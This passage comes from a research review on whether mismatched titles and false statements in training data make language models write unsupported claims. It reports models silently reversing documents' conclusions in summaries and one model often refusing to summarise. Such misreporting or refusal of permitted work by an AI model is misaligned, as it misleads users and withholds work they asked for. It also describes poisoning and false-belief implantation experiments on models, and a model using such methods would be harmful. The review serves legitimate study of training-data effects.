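A headline that survives conversion might still have no effect if models ignore it. Freeburg's study tests this for headings in books. It also counts headings written in Markdown, which marks them with a # sign, and finds them in only 0.12% of FineWeb documents (0.19% on a recount). The count misses headlines in FineWeb because Trafilatura's plain text keeps their words but leaves out the # sign.

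For the main experiment, Freeburg prepared up to three versions of each of 21 works of narrative or sustained argument: one with headings in Markdown, one with the same headings as bare lines, and one with no headings. Freeburg then measured how well five trained models, with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, predicted passages of ordinary prose later in each work. The passages were identical in every version, so any difference had to come from the headings.

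Deleting the headings made the prose harder to predict for all five models. The effect was small, between 1% and 3% of what the same models gained from seeing about 7,000 more tokens of the book. Swapping Markdown headings for bare lines made no detectable difference. A sixth model, which Freeburg added later, also did worse without headings, but it predicted the prose slightly better after a bare heading than after one in Markdown. Overall, the presence of a heading seems to affect the models' predictions, while its formatting seems to matter little.

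Freeburg ran another test on all of *Moby-Dick* with one of the models. Removing the chapter headings raised the model's loss by about 0.05 bits per byte over the first 16 tokens of a chapter. The increase fell to about 0.001 bits per byte between 257 and 1,024 tokens, and beyond that Freeburg could not distinguish it from zero. A second book, by Francis Galton, gave a similar curve with a larger increase at the start. A typical news article is several hundred tokens long, so if headlines work the same way, they would affect the model's predictions for most of the article.

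Headlines may not work the same way as chapter headings, because a headline makes a claim. In the main experiment, Freeburg deleted headings only from the twelve works that use bare labels such as "CHAPTER IV.", to avoid removing information along with the heading. *Moby-Dick* has real chapter titles, and part of the harm from deleting them may come from losing their words. A headline that fits its article should help a model more than a label does, but a misleading one might help less, or even hurt.

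Freeburg's method could directly measure how far a finished model relies on headlines. One would put first a fitting headline and then a misleading one above the same article, and compare how well the model predicts the text. This wouldn't show how the model came to rely on headlines, since Freeburg only tested existing models.

Freeburg also tested whether models restore missing headings by deleting the headings from passages and having two of the smaller models continue the text from points where the author had begun a new chapter. With ordinary random sampling, the 62 continuations contained only one apparent heading, which was actually a numbered endnote. This fits the context view that a model writes titles where the surrounding text has them. But the test covered only chapter labels, so it provides little evidence about how a model would respond if asked for a headline.

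### A model trained on title tags

Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021), in *HTLM*, kept page titles, which most extractors now drop. They argued that models can learn useful things from HTML, and that title tags in particular "can be excellent summaries" of their pages. They stripped scripts, page furniture and most of the markup from a January 2021 Common Crawl snapshot, removing 94% of the characters on an average page. They then trained a model of about 400 million parameters on the remaining 23 terabytes of simplified HTML.

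The researchers hid random stretches of each page and trained the model to reconstruct them from the rest. When a hidden stretch fell inside a title, the model had to work out the title from the text below it, whereas ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict the text from the title above it. If the hidden title was false, this directly trained the model to write false titles.

To get a summary, the researchers placed an article inside a web page with an empty title tag and had HTLM fill it in, given a hint about the desired length. Without any training on summaries, HTLM beat the best earlier system on all four summarization datasets they tried. On the Gigaword headlines, it led by more than 8 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches one written by a person.

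The ROUGE score cannot show whether the title tags taught the model to overclaim. ROUGE compares a generated headline with the published one, not with the article, so an unsupported detail raises the score if the published headline also contains it. Kang and Hashimoto found that such details are common in Gigaword titles.

An example in the HTLM paper suggests that the problem was real. Aghajanyan and colleagues use an article about three Al Jazeera journalists on trial in Cairo to show that their hints control the length of a headline. Asked for about 5 tokens, the model called the men "Three Egyptian journalists". At 8 and 12 tokens it called them "Three British journalists", and at 15 "Three British-Egyptian journalists". These descriptions can't all be right, and the article describes one of the men as Canadian-Egyptian. A single example can't show how often such errors happened, or whether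 mismatched title tags caused them.

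## Whether models trained on mismatched pairs write unsupported headlines

Matsumaru and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They removed mismatched pairs from the training data of headline-writing models, and models trained on the cleaner data wrote fewer unsupported headlines. But these were small models from 2020, and most of the mismatch in their data came from cropped articles rather than misleading headlines, so it is not obvious what the result implies for current models.

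### How cropping created most of the mismatch

In the usual Gigaword task, which other researchers set up in 2015, the model sees only one sentence of each article, averaging 31 words, while the full article averages 478. Matsumaru and colleagues also used a Japanese collection that contains only the first three sentences of each newspaper article, because a version with full texts would have cost much more.

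Three people judged 1,000 pairs in each language, and a headline counted as entailed if at least two of them thought it was. Judges allowed paraphrase and rounding, so they accepted "70,000 employees" when the text referred to 69,700 local people. They rejected "Three foreign boxers join British stable" because the source reported that a British promoter had signed three world title contenders, but nothing in the source showed that they were foreign.

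The first sentence of the article entailed the headline in 70.3% of the English pairs and 61.4% of the Japanese pairs. The full article entailed it in 92.8% of the English pairs and 94.2% of the Japanese pairs. Cropping articles to their first sentence therefore caused about three quarters of the English mismatch and 85% of the Japanese.

The remaining cases, 7.2% of the English headlines and 5.8% of the Japanese ones, give a rough measure of real title-body mismatch in professional news. The English figure is probably too low for the web at large, because the 2015 dataset already excluded headlines that contained a question mark or a colon, or that shared no significant word with the article's first sentence. Those filters would have removed many titles that withheld information or were off-topic.

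Training data doesn't indicate why a pair is mismatched, but cropping affects the kind of unsupported material that a model learns to write. The headline details left unsupported by cropping are mostly ones that the full article supports further down, such as names and dates. A headline like "Coffee prevents migraine" would teach the model something different, because it makes a stronger claim than the evidence anywhere in the article supports.

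### Filtering the pairs

Matsumaru and colleagues built a classifier because 3.8 million English pairs were too many to check by hand. They further trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that already had some training in judging entailment, on 761 of the hand-labelled pairs and tested it on 179 others. It agreed with the human majority on 91.7% of them, whereas a program that always answered "entailed" would have scored about 75%. At an error rate of 8.3%, the classifier would misjudge more than 300,000 pairs in the full set.

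The English classifier accepted 71% of the English pairs. The Japanese classifier, which was right 83.9% of the time, accepted only 49%. Human judges had accepted 61.4% of similar pairs, so the Japanese classifier probably rejected many good ones.

Filtering also shrinks the training set, which alone could change how a model writes. To control for this, the researchers used self-training, in which a model wrote new headlines for the texts whose original headlines the filter had rejected, and returned these pairs to the training set. The original and repaired sets then contained the same source texts and differed only in the headlines of about 29% of them. For headline writing, this is nearly the experiment that is missing for pretraining, but machine-written headlines may also be plainer than journalists' headlines, and so safer to imitate.

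The team then trained a small model from scratch on each set.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | ROUGE-1 | Entailed, according to the classifier | Truthful, according to a human judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original | 3.8 million | 35.80 | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| English, filtered | 2.7 million | 35.24 | 91.5% | Not judged |
| English, filtered with new headlines added | 3.8 million | 35.85 | 93.6% | 85.3% |
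| Japanese, original | 1.7 million | 48.08 | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| Japanese, filtered | 0.8 million | 46.08 | 95.7% | Not judged |
| Japanese, filtered with new headlines added | 1.7 million | 45.62 | 96.3% | 92.7% |

The classifier's scores are somewhat circular, since the same classifier chose the training pairs. A model could learn to write headlines that the classifier wrongly accepts. A human check guards against this, but only one person judged the headlines, 109 from each model. The number of truthful English headlines rose from 84 to 93. If the two groups are treated as independent samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The Japanese gain, from 98 to 101, is too small to mean much.

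Still, the English gain was about 8 points on both measures, and the classifier's figure is based on 10,000 headlines. The effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The model trained on the original pairs added unsupported details to some headlines. For a sentence about suspected Muslim militants who shot five members of a village patrol, it wrote "Suspected Militants Kill Five in Kashmir", although the sentence named no place and Kashmir was wrong. The model trained on the repaired pairs left the place out. For a sentence about rising share prices in Tokyo, the model trained on the original pairs added "dollar lower against yen". This was a sensible guess because the two often happen together, but the sentence didn't mention currencies. Both additions fit Kang and Hashimoto's argument that a model trained on mismatched pairs learns to supply the sort of detail that headlines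 usually contain.

After the data was repaired, the model still wrote untruthful headlines, but their number fell from 24 to 15 of the 109 in English. Some of the remaining errors may come from bad pairs that the classifier missed, and others may be ordinary mistakes of a small model.

The English ROUGE scores barely changed, so a team that tracked only ROUGE would have seen no reason to clean its data. Matsumaru and colleagues had found the same problem in UniLM, the best model of the time. They measured how many of the words in its headlines came from the source sentence, which had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ROUGE score.

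### Planting and repairing unsupported sentences

Another way to test the idea is to add mismatch to clean data. In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) did this with Autochart, a handcrafted dataset of charts and written summaries in which every statement has a basis in the chart. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a random sentence from each summary, and inserted the continuation at a random place in the summary. They then trained one copy of the T5 model on the clean summaries and another on the altered ones.

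Researchers found no outside information in 50 summaries from the copy of the model trained on clean summaries, but found 27 instances in 50 from the copy trained on altered ones. This is the clearest evidence that unsupported text in training examples can cause unsupported text in a model's output. The test is crude, though, because the copy trained on altered summaries also repeated itself in 43 of its 50 outputs, so the planted sentences did damage well beyond teaching it to add facts. Supporters of the data-quality view would expect this wider damage.

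The researchers then studied chart summaries from a statistics website, where 20 of a sample of 50 contained information that was not in the chart. They used an entailment classifier to delete unsupported sentences. After training on the cleaned set, T5 added outside information in 4 of 50 summaries, down from 18. In a separate survey, 25 participants reported outside information in 17% of cases, down from 38%. Outside information became less common even though the classifier had handled 31 of 100 summaries incorrectly. The main drawback was that the new model's summaries were often short, with 28% only one sentence long.

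Deletion works less well when most of the data is faulty. Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, studied summaries of hospital stays, which doctors write partly from knowledge that isn't in the patient's notes. By the researchers' automatic tests, the notes did not fully support 59% of about a million summary sentences. The researchers chose to rewrite these sentences instead of deleting them.

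The researchers created training examples for a rewriting model by having another model swap wrong medical terms into well-supported sentences. The rewriting model learned to recover the original sentence from the corrupted one and the notes. They then ran it on the unsupported sentences, one of which described a patient who was coughing frequently and received two cough medicines. The relevant notes mentioned the cough and a breathing machine but not the medicines, and the rewritten sentence mentioned the cough and the machine.

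The researchers trained summary-writing models on several versions of the data and counted the medical terms in their output that had no basis in the notes:

- The original data led to a rate of 36.8%.
- Dropping the worst-supported summaries halved it to 18.4%, but the model also covered slightly less of what a good summary should include (46.9%, against 48.2%).
- Rewriting the bad sentences cut the rate to between 3.8% and 5.6%, depending on how freely the rewriting model could paraphrase, and raised coverage to between 54.0% and 57.1%.

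A clinician rated summaries for ten patients on a five-point scale. Consistency with the notes rose from 1.5 with the original data to 3.5 with a rewritten version. Coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7, perhaps because the rewriting model worked on one sentence at a time. With one rater and ten patients, the drop in coherence could easily be noise.

Two milder remedies barely helped. Kang and Hashimoto's method, which ignores the worst-fitting examples after an initial period of ordinary training, left the rate at 36.3%. Adams and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to write unsupported headlines during the initial period and did not unlearn it. The "hallucination knob" of *Controlled Hallucinations*, which labels each training example by how well its source supports it, left the rate at 36.5%.

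This result counts somewhat against the context view, because the model had an explicit label and still invented nearly as much. But the labels were crude, since they depended on how many words a summary shared with the notes, and the model had little good data to learn from. A large collection of web pages might offer better clues.

### Title-passage pairs in embedding models

Some models, such as embedding models, can train on titles but do not write them. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have similar vectors and a search program can find them. Wang, Yang and colleagues introduced a family of these models called E5 in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022). They collected about 1.3 billion pairs of short and long texts, including titles and passages from Common Crawl and news sites, questions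 and answers, and Reddit posts with their comments.

For a title q and its own passage p, training minimizes

loss = −log [ exp(s(q, p)) / ( exp(s(q, p)) + Σⱼ exp(s(q, pⱼ)) ) ]

The pⱼ are the passages from the other pairs in the same training batch, which holds 32,768 pairs. The score s is the cosine similarity of the two vectors divided by 0.01, which magnifies small differences. If the similarity is 0.80 for the title's own passage and 0.75 for the next most similar passage, the scores are 80 and 75. The model then gives the right passage a probability of about 99.3%, and the loss is close to zero.

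The loss depends only on whether a passage is closer to its title than other passages are, not on whether the passage supports the title. If the coffee page's text reported that coffee does not prevent migraine, training would still push the vectors of the title and text together. The model makes no claims, so such a page can't teach it to overclaim, but it does teach the model to place a claim and its denial close together.

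Wang and colleagues knew that many of their pairs were poor, so they removed most of them with a consistency filter. They trained a model on all 1.3 billion pairs, then used it to rank each title's paired passage against a million random ones. They kept a pair only if its passage ranked first or second, which left about 270 million pairs. The idea is that a neural network learns the regular pattern in its data before it memorizes the exceptions, so a model early in training will tend to rank badly matched passages low.

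To see what this does to misleading titles, suppose the million random passages include 200 about migraine, only one of which also discusses coffee.

| Title | Body | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds" | The weak headache-diary study | Stays, because almost nothing else covers both coffee and migraine |
| "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds" | A report that coffee does not prevent migraine | Stays for the same reason |
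| "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds" | A request to accept cookies | Goes, because all 200 migraine passages are closer to the title |
| "You won't believe what this everyday drink does!" | The weak headache-diary study | Probably goes, because many passages about drinks fit such a vague title |

The filter should therefore remove off-topic pages and many pages whose titles withhold information, including some that deliver what their titles promise. It should keep pages whose titles exaggerate or contradict the content, as long as those titles are specific. These are predictions from the filter's rule, and nobody appears to have counted the pages in the filtered data that contradict their titles.

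Wang and colleagues measured the filter's effect on search by comparing models on six retrieval tests. With a million training pairs, filtering raised the average score from 34.9 to 40.7. With their full dataset, it raised the score from 50.0 to 51.6, even though the filtered set was about a fifth of the size. Off-topic pairs evidently harm search models, especially when training data is scarce.

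Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024) also used this method in *Nomic Embed*, cutting 470 million pairs to about 235 million. They found that a small model often used for this filtering regularly discarded good pairs that had few words in common, so they switched to a larger one. A filter that relies on shared words would favour a page that contradicts its title using the same words over one that supports it in different words. Four news collections supplied only about 0.6% of the filtered pairs. In *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models*, Nussbaum and Duderstadt (2025) applied the same top-two rule to a multilingual collection drawn from web pages and news, which left 1.6 billion pairs.

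E5 learns something about contradiction only in a later training stage, from a much smaller labelled entailment dataset, where the loss pushes a sentence away from another that contradicts it. When Wang and colleagues used only this dataset in that stage, the model's score for judging whether sentences mean the same thing rose from 69.5 to 81.1, but its retrieval score fell from 42.9 to 38.3. This may be partly because the two tasks conflict, since someone who searches for "coffee prevents migraine" probably wants to find the study that disproves it.

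### Post-training and the summaries of newer models

Matsumaru and colleagues' models learned to write only from pairs of articles and headlines. A modern chatbot goes through pretraining and then several stages of post-training. In post-training, developers first show it good answers and then usually train it on pairs of better and worse answers, a step called preference training. Either of these post-training steps could introduce unfaithful writing that has nothing to do with web titles.

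In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested for one such problem. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each about 264 words long and styled as a report on a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one reached a conclusion that models tend to treat as true and the other reached an opposing conclusion, such as a false health claim. They asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarize both documents, and another model judged whether each summary reported the conclusion faithfully. Their main measure is the faithfulness rate for the conclusions models tend to treat as true minus the rate for the opposing ones.

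Every model tested was faithful to believed conclusions more often than to others, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, which was faithful to about 99% of the believed conclusions and 67% of the others. Sonnet often refused to write a summary. Some other models reversed the document's conclusion without telling the reader.

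Zahraei and colleagues compared versions of two model families from different stages of training. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, the gap was 4.2 points after training on example answers and 31.2 points after preference training. On documents about safety-related topics, such as medical misinformation and social bias, the share of summaries that silently reversed the conclusion rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

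Pretraining doesn't seem to be the source of the unfaithfulness. The researchers compared the probabilities that each version of OLMo 3 assigned to a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries. On safety-related topics, the pretrained model assigned higher probability to the faithful summaries more often than the finished model did. On other topics, post-training made the model more faithful.

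The researchers also removed safety examples from the data in their own training runs, which made the model's summaries of safety-related documents 7.5 points more faithful after preference training. In another experiment, they rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary of an opposing document counted as the better answer. This cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

That last experiment resembles Matsumaru and colleagues' repair, and in both, better examples made the model more faithful without fixing it completely. The result also fits Marks and colleagues' prediction that bad examples matter most in the later stages of training. Zahraei and colleagues note that they can't tell whether their particular preference-training method causes the harm or whether any method would do the same with such data.

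However, the models softened, corrected or reversed claims they took to be false, which is nearly the opposite of what a misleading headline might teach. There was almost no gap on documents about moral, political or unsettled scientific questions, where the models had no firm belief. If the coffee study was obscure enough, a model of this kind might report it accurately.

The near-perfect scores on believed conclusions are weak evidence that pretraining on the web's misleading titles has done current models little harm. Zahraei and colleagues sorted summaries into eight categories, including one for summaries that weaken a claim but none for summaries that strengthen it. The documents also presented their conclusions as firm results of large studies, which left little room to exaggerate. A better test would measure how often models summarizing the headache-diary study turn "drank coffee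 and had fewer attacks" into "coffee prevents migraine".

In a further test, seven models summarized 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When simply asked for a summary, they were unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of the posts, mostly by hedging the claims. Only two of 4,592 responses reversed a claim without saying so. The problem thus seems milder with ordinary web text than with the formal documents.

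### A model trained on millions of headlined articles

*Reading the News* (Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2026) offers some evidence of how next-token training on news affects headline writing. The researchers continued pretraining two models from the French company Mistral on 14.6 million Swedish news articles published between 1991 and 2026, using only articles with both a headline and body text. They mixed in code and other text because training on the news articles alone had made the smaller model worse.

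The researchers then showed the models the text of 8,192 held-out articles, with three examples of the task, and asked for headlines. They scored each headline by how closely its characters and words matched the editor's version.

For the larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 18.4 to between 21.3 and 21.6, depending on the training method, which suggests that training on whole articles helps a little with writing headlines. But training to follow instructions raised the score much more than training on millions of headlines did. Mistral's own instruction-following version, which hadn't had the extra training on Swedish news, scored 29.3. When the researchers added the difference between that version's weights and the original model's to one of their news-trained models, the result scored 29.8.

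These scores don't measure whether the headlines were true to their articles. Like ROUGE, the measure rewards an unsupported detail if the editor's headline includes it too. Borggren and colleagues used no human judges, and they acknowledge that automatic scores alone can't show how useful the models would be in a newsroom.

### Whether the 2020 result carries over

The direction of the 2020 result probably holds for any model trained directly on pairs of articles and headlines. The chart and hospital studies found the same thing with different tasks and models, as did Zahraei and colleagues when they rebuilt their preference pairs. If a publisher trained a current model to write headlines from its own archive, the model would probably pick up some of the headline-writing habits found there, including the bad ones.

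The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Matsumaru and colleagues' model was trained only on a few million pairs, about 30% of them mismatched. A current model already summarizes well before it is trained on a publisher's headlines, so it might need fewer bad examples to change its style, or it might be less affected by them. With the full article as input, the share of mismatched pairs would also fall to around 7% for news like Gigaword, though it would be higher for an outlet that routinely exaggerates.

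There is less reason to expect the result to carry over to pretraining, where the title usually comes before the text (HTLM, which hides titles, is an exception). The 2020 experiment shows only that the bad-lesson view describes a real effect in a related kind of training. These studies also don't show whether the habit would spread to other writing, because they all tested models on the task they were trained for or on closely related summaries.

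Someone with access to the Swedish models could test part of this by running an entailment classifier on the headlines the models generated before and after the extra training. If unsupported headlines became more common, that would be the first good evidence that training on articles with their titles on top is enough to make models write such headlines. The editors' own headlines would need the same check to measure how much mismatch the training data contained.

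## Whether a false claim is learned even when the text corrects it

Suppose a larger trial finds no benefit, and the editors of Daily Health correct the coffee article to say that coffee does not prevent migraine, but forget to change the title, "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds". If somebody puts this page in a model's prompt and asks whether the title is fair, the model can compare the title with the text. If the page is in the training data instead, the question is what the model learns about coffee.

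Spotting a misleading title and learning the right facts from the page are separate abilities, since nobody asks a model during pretraining whether a title is fair. Current models are uneven at spotting a mismatch even when they can see the whole page. The evidence about what they learn from such a page is less direct and more discouraging.

### Spotting a mismatch in the prompt

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, tested how the wording of Chinese headlines affects a model's judgment of the news. They first surveyed 63,926 headlines from three outlets. Health had the largest share of heavily slanted headlines (those that used suspense, threats or several manipulative devices at once), at 25.2%.

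The researchers wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented. One headline was neutral, one used a negative verb, one combined emotional wording with an approximate number, one gave the event a positive slant, and one put the neutral version in the passive voice. Four Chinese models (DeepSeek, MiMo, Dots and LongCat) rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, both on five-point scales.

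All four models rated the negative and emotional headlines the most misleading. A negative verb raised the rating by 0.33 to 1.06 points over the neutral version. The models also distinguished slanted headlines from plain ones in 29 pairs from real news.

The same wording still swayed the models' severity ratings. Emotional headlines raised them by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive ones lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. A model could therefore mark a headline as misleading and still overestimate the severity of the event, so noticing a slant evidently does not ensure that a model corrects for it, even within a single prompt.

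Adding the article reduced the shift in severity by 54% to 80%, depending on the model. If those reductions apply to the emotional headlines, Dots would still overrate severity by about 0.2 points and MiMo by about 0.35. Zhou and Zhang report this reduction only for severity. The models saw only headlines when giving the main misleadingness ratings, so those ratings reflect sensitivity to style more than the ability to compare a title with its text. Zhou and Zhang also give no confidence intervals for the models' shifts, and some of their headlines changed several things at once.

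*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a task that does require reading the article: finding news previews that mislead by leaving something out. A preview is the headline and picture that people see on social media. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article describes public concern that aggressive operations are affecting ordinary immigrants.

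The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 label the previews and kept only those that both models labeled the same way. They then gave a range of open models 1,000 previews, half of them misleading, together with the full articles.

| Model | Misleading previews it missed | Fair previews it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58% | 5% |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 42% | 15% |
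| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24% | 4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 21% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on the task | 12% | 16% |

LLaVA-7B labeled every preview fair. GLM, which generates long reasoning before answering, caught more of the misleading previews but often labeled harmless gaps as deception. The last row shows that a small model can learn the task from 5,000 examples. Its training included one description of what a reader would infer from the preview and another of what the full article supports.

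These cases were relatively clear, since two strong models had agreed on them. But an omission is harder to spot than a direct contradiction, and most of these models would probably do better on the rewritten coffee page.

### Mixing false statements into the training text

Churina and colleagues measured how repeated training on a false version of a fact affects a model that has already learned the true one. They took 52 well-established facts and gave each a plausible false alternative. For example, one fact was that hockey players hit a rubber object called a "puck", and the false alternative was "ball". They wrote both versions as news items, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, social media posts and academic prose. Then they continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on these passages, and varied the share that contained the false answer.

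When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% for every model when 90% or more were false, with the largest model reaching about 64%. Answers that matched neither version mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the models were replacing right answers with false ones, with little sign of growing uncertainty. These changes tended to happen suddenly, after long stretches of training in which a model's preference barely changed.

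The 50% condition looks most like a page that makes a false claim once and corrects it once. But the true and false statements were in separate passages, with no indication that one corrected the other. The models had also already learned the truth before the experiment, which would not be the case for an obscure claim about coffee.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, ran a similar test with capital cities. For each of 11 countries, their training data had 465 sentences that named the true capital and 500 that named a false one, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After training, two small Qwen models each preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. When the false sentences were increased to 1,000 against the same 465 true ones, both models preferred the false capital every time. Here too, how much the true sentences helped depended mainly on how many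 there were.

In Churina and colleagues' study, the change went well beyond repeating a sentence:

- The false answers appeared across several question formats, including true-or-false questions.
- When the researchers asked in Russian, correct answers also became rarer, although all the training passages were in English. The models gave more unclear answers in Russian and fewer clearly false ones.
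- Asked to justify a false answer, a model early in training wrote a fluent defence of it, such as that helium has four protons. (It has two.) Later in training, the false answer remained but the defence broke down into loops and fragments.
- Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply, much more than after the same kind of training without false passages. Tests of truthfulness and helpfulness mostly held steady, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved at formal logic.

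The improvement in logic is odd and is a reason to be careful with the other benchmark results. Training a model for 12,000 steps on variations of 52 facts is very unusual. In a real crawl, a false title about coffee would appear among billions of sentences about other things.

### Claims that a text takes back

None of those passages contained both a false claim and its correction. The reasoning that newer models write out before they answer often contains both, and Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied it in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*.

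The setting was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several attempts at a question and training makes the better attempts more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer. If the model writes in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back, and then correctly names Everest as the highest mountain, training reinforces the whole attempt, including the sentence about Arizona. Across six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, about 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false fact.

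To find out whether the models remembered these facts, Atmakuru and Goyal turned each one into a multiple-choice question. The options were the model's own false fact and three other plausible answers. They then calculated a memorization score:

m(h) = [ a(Mₚ₊₁, h) + … + a(M_T, h) ] / (T − p) − a(Mₚ, h)

Here h is the false fact, p is the training step at which the model wrote it, T is the last step, and Mⱼ is the model at step j. The value of a is 1 if the model picks the false fact and 0 otherwise. The score is how often the model picks the false fact after writing it, minus the value of a just before.

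The researchers saved eight versions of each model during training, plus the starting one. Suppose a model writes the Arizona claim between the second and third saved versions. If the second version doesn't pick Arizona and three of the remaining six do, the score is 0.5. If the second version had already picked Arizona, the score would be −0.5. Averaging the scores over many facts and multiplying by 100 gives the change in percentage points.

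The average was 4.83 points for false facts from attempts that earned a reward, and 0.17 for false facts that the models wrote about questions outside the training set. The difference makes it unlikely that the models were just becoming more confident in whatever they already tended to write. A second pass over the training questions did not weaken the models' memory of the false facts.

Retracting a claim made almost no difference. The models retracted claims often enough to compare only in the trivia tests, where the scores for retracted and unretracted facts differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. For the smallest Qwen model, the scores were 3.28 for retracted facts and 3.46 for unretracted ones.

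The multiple-choice options do not seem to include the true answer, since the researchers treat "None of the above" as correct when they add it to the list. The score therefore shows that a model has come to favour the false fact it was trained on over other false facts, but not that it would choose that fact over the truth or write it in answer to an open question. Models did become 7.23 points less likely to choose "None of the above", and the false statements became more probable as continuations of the question, so the effect appears in more than one form of test. The researchers did not measure whether the retraction also taught the models the right fact.

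In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used much blunter warnings than a retraction in a model's reasoning, which may be only a few words long. They generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each that presupposed a false fact, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them along with ordinary web text. In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. In another, a longer notice also identified the false parts.

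The notices weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. When the researchers showed the model a document with a notice and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily found the notice and recognised the document as false, yet it had still learned the false claim in training.

This also counts against a strong form of the context view, on which a model would learn how reliable such documents are without adopting their claims. One exception fits that view better: when Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats that opened with an instruction to pretend the false fact was true, it did not adopt the belief. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. However, the same instruction gave weaker protection at the top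 of a document, which is closer to a web page than a chat is.

### How much carries over to the coffee page

None of the training experiments here, including those by Churina and colleagues and by Atmakuru and Goyal, tested titles. The finding most likely to carry over to titles is that a correction does not cancel a false claim. Pretraining reinforces the coffee title whatever the text reports, much as a reward for the final answer reinforces the sentence about Arizona, so the model has to learn the truth separately from the text that follows the title.

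The title may have an advantage because it comes first. *Where is the answer?* (2024) measures how well models recall facts from different positions in a training document. With the best training method it compares, models gave exactly the right answer for 60.1% of facts in the first position, and for 21.3% to 26.9% in the five later ones. Longer training with the ordinary method mainly improved recall from the first position. This is probably because a model learns a late sentence with the earlier text in view, but then has to recall it from a question alone. These facts were true and did not contradict one another, so the gap may be a different size for a title and its correction.

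The coffee page has a single false line and a whole article after it, so the text has the advantage of length. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, by contrast, a short notice contradicted hundreds of words that supported the false claim, and the model was trained on tens of thousands of these documents. If the coffee article said in nine different ways that coffee doesn't prevent migraine, the mix would resemble Churina and colleagues' 10% condition, in which false answers were rare. But most articles state their main finding once or twice and spend the rest on other details, such as who ran the trial. The headline may also appear alone in links and social media posts, where no correction follows it.

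These results support the data-quality view's prediction that a correction helps about as much as it makes the true claim appear more often. Churina and colleagues' figures fit this prediction best, although their passages didn't allow the models to recognise a correction as one. Whether a model can learn that a particular site's titles are unreliable is a separate question, which experiments with labelled reliable and unreliable statements address more directly.

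Often the text is more careful than its title but doesn't contradict it. Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment is close to this case. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires, and 183 people faced legal action of some kind.

The researchers wrote training passages that combined either number with either wording, "charged" or "arrested for arson", and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times on each combination. When the passages used the arrest wording, seven of the 12 answers about the fires stated that police had arrested people for arson if the number was correct (24), and eight did if it was wrong. None did when the passages used the charge wording, whichever number they gave. A correct figure beside an overstated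 claim did not stop the model from learning the claim. The experiment covers only one story and one small model, but an exaggerated title above accurate numbers might well have the same effect.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested something like a correction published separately later. They first taught a model false capitals in place of the true ones, then trained it on the true ones. The model again preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But it did badly in a game where it answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and a fixed rule used its answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. The picks were right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 88.4% for a model that had the same training on the true capitals but had never learned the false ones.

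The damage was much smaller when the false sentences appeared alongside true ones from the start, as they would on a page that corrects its own title. After the same kind of repair, those models were right in 82.7% of games. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the true sentences may not fully explain the smaller damage.

A correction works much better in the prompt than in the training text. Tian and Rizoiu took the models that had learned the arson story from the original Facebook posts and gave them a short explanation of the legal categories along with the question. None of the 12 answers then claimed arson arrests, though three still gave the wrong number of people charged. A chatbot that looks up the rewritten coffee article before it answers therefore has a good chance of answering correctly about coffee, even if it learned the old headline in training.

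## Whether models learn to discount unreliable sources

If Daily Health often runs titles that its articles don't support, a model might learn to rely less on the site's later titles. Experiments show that small models can learn something like this without being trained specifically to do it. The effect is small, though, and finished chatbots often repeat claims from unreliable sources even when they can identify those sources as unreliable.

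### An experiment with random tags

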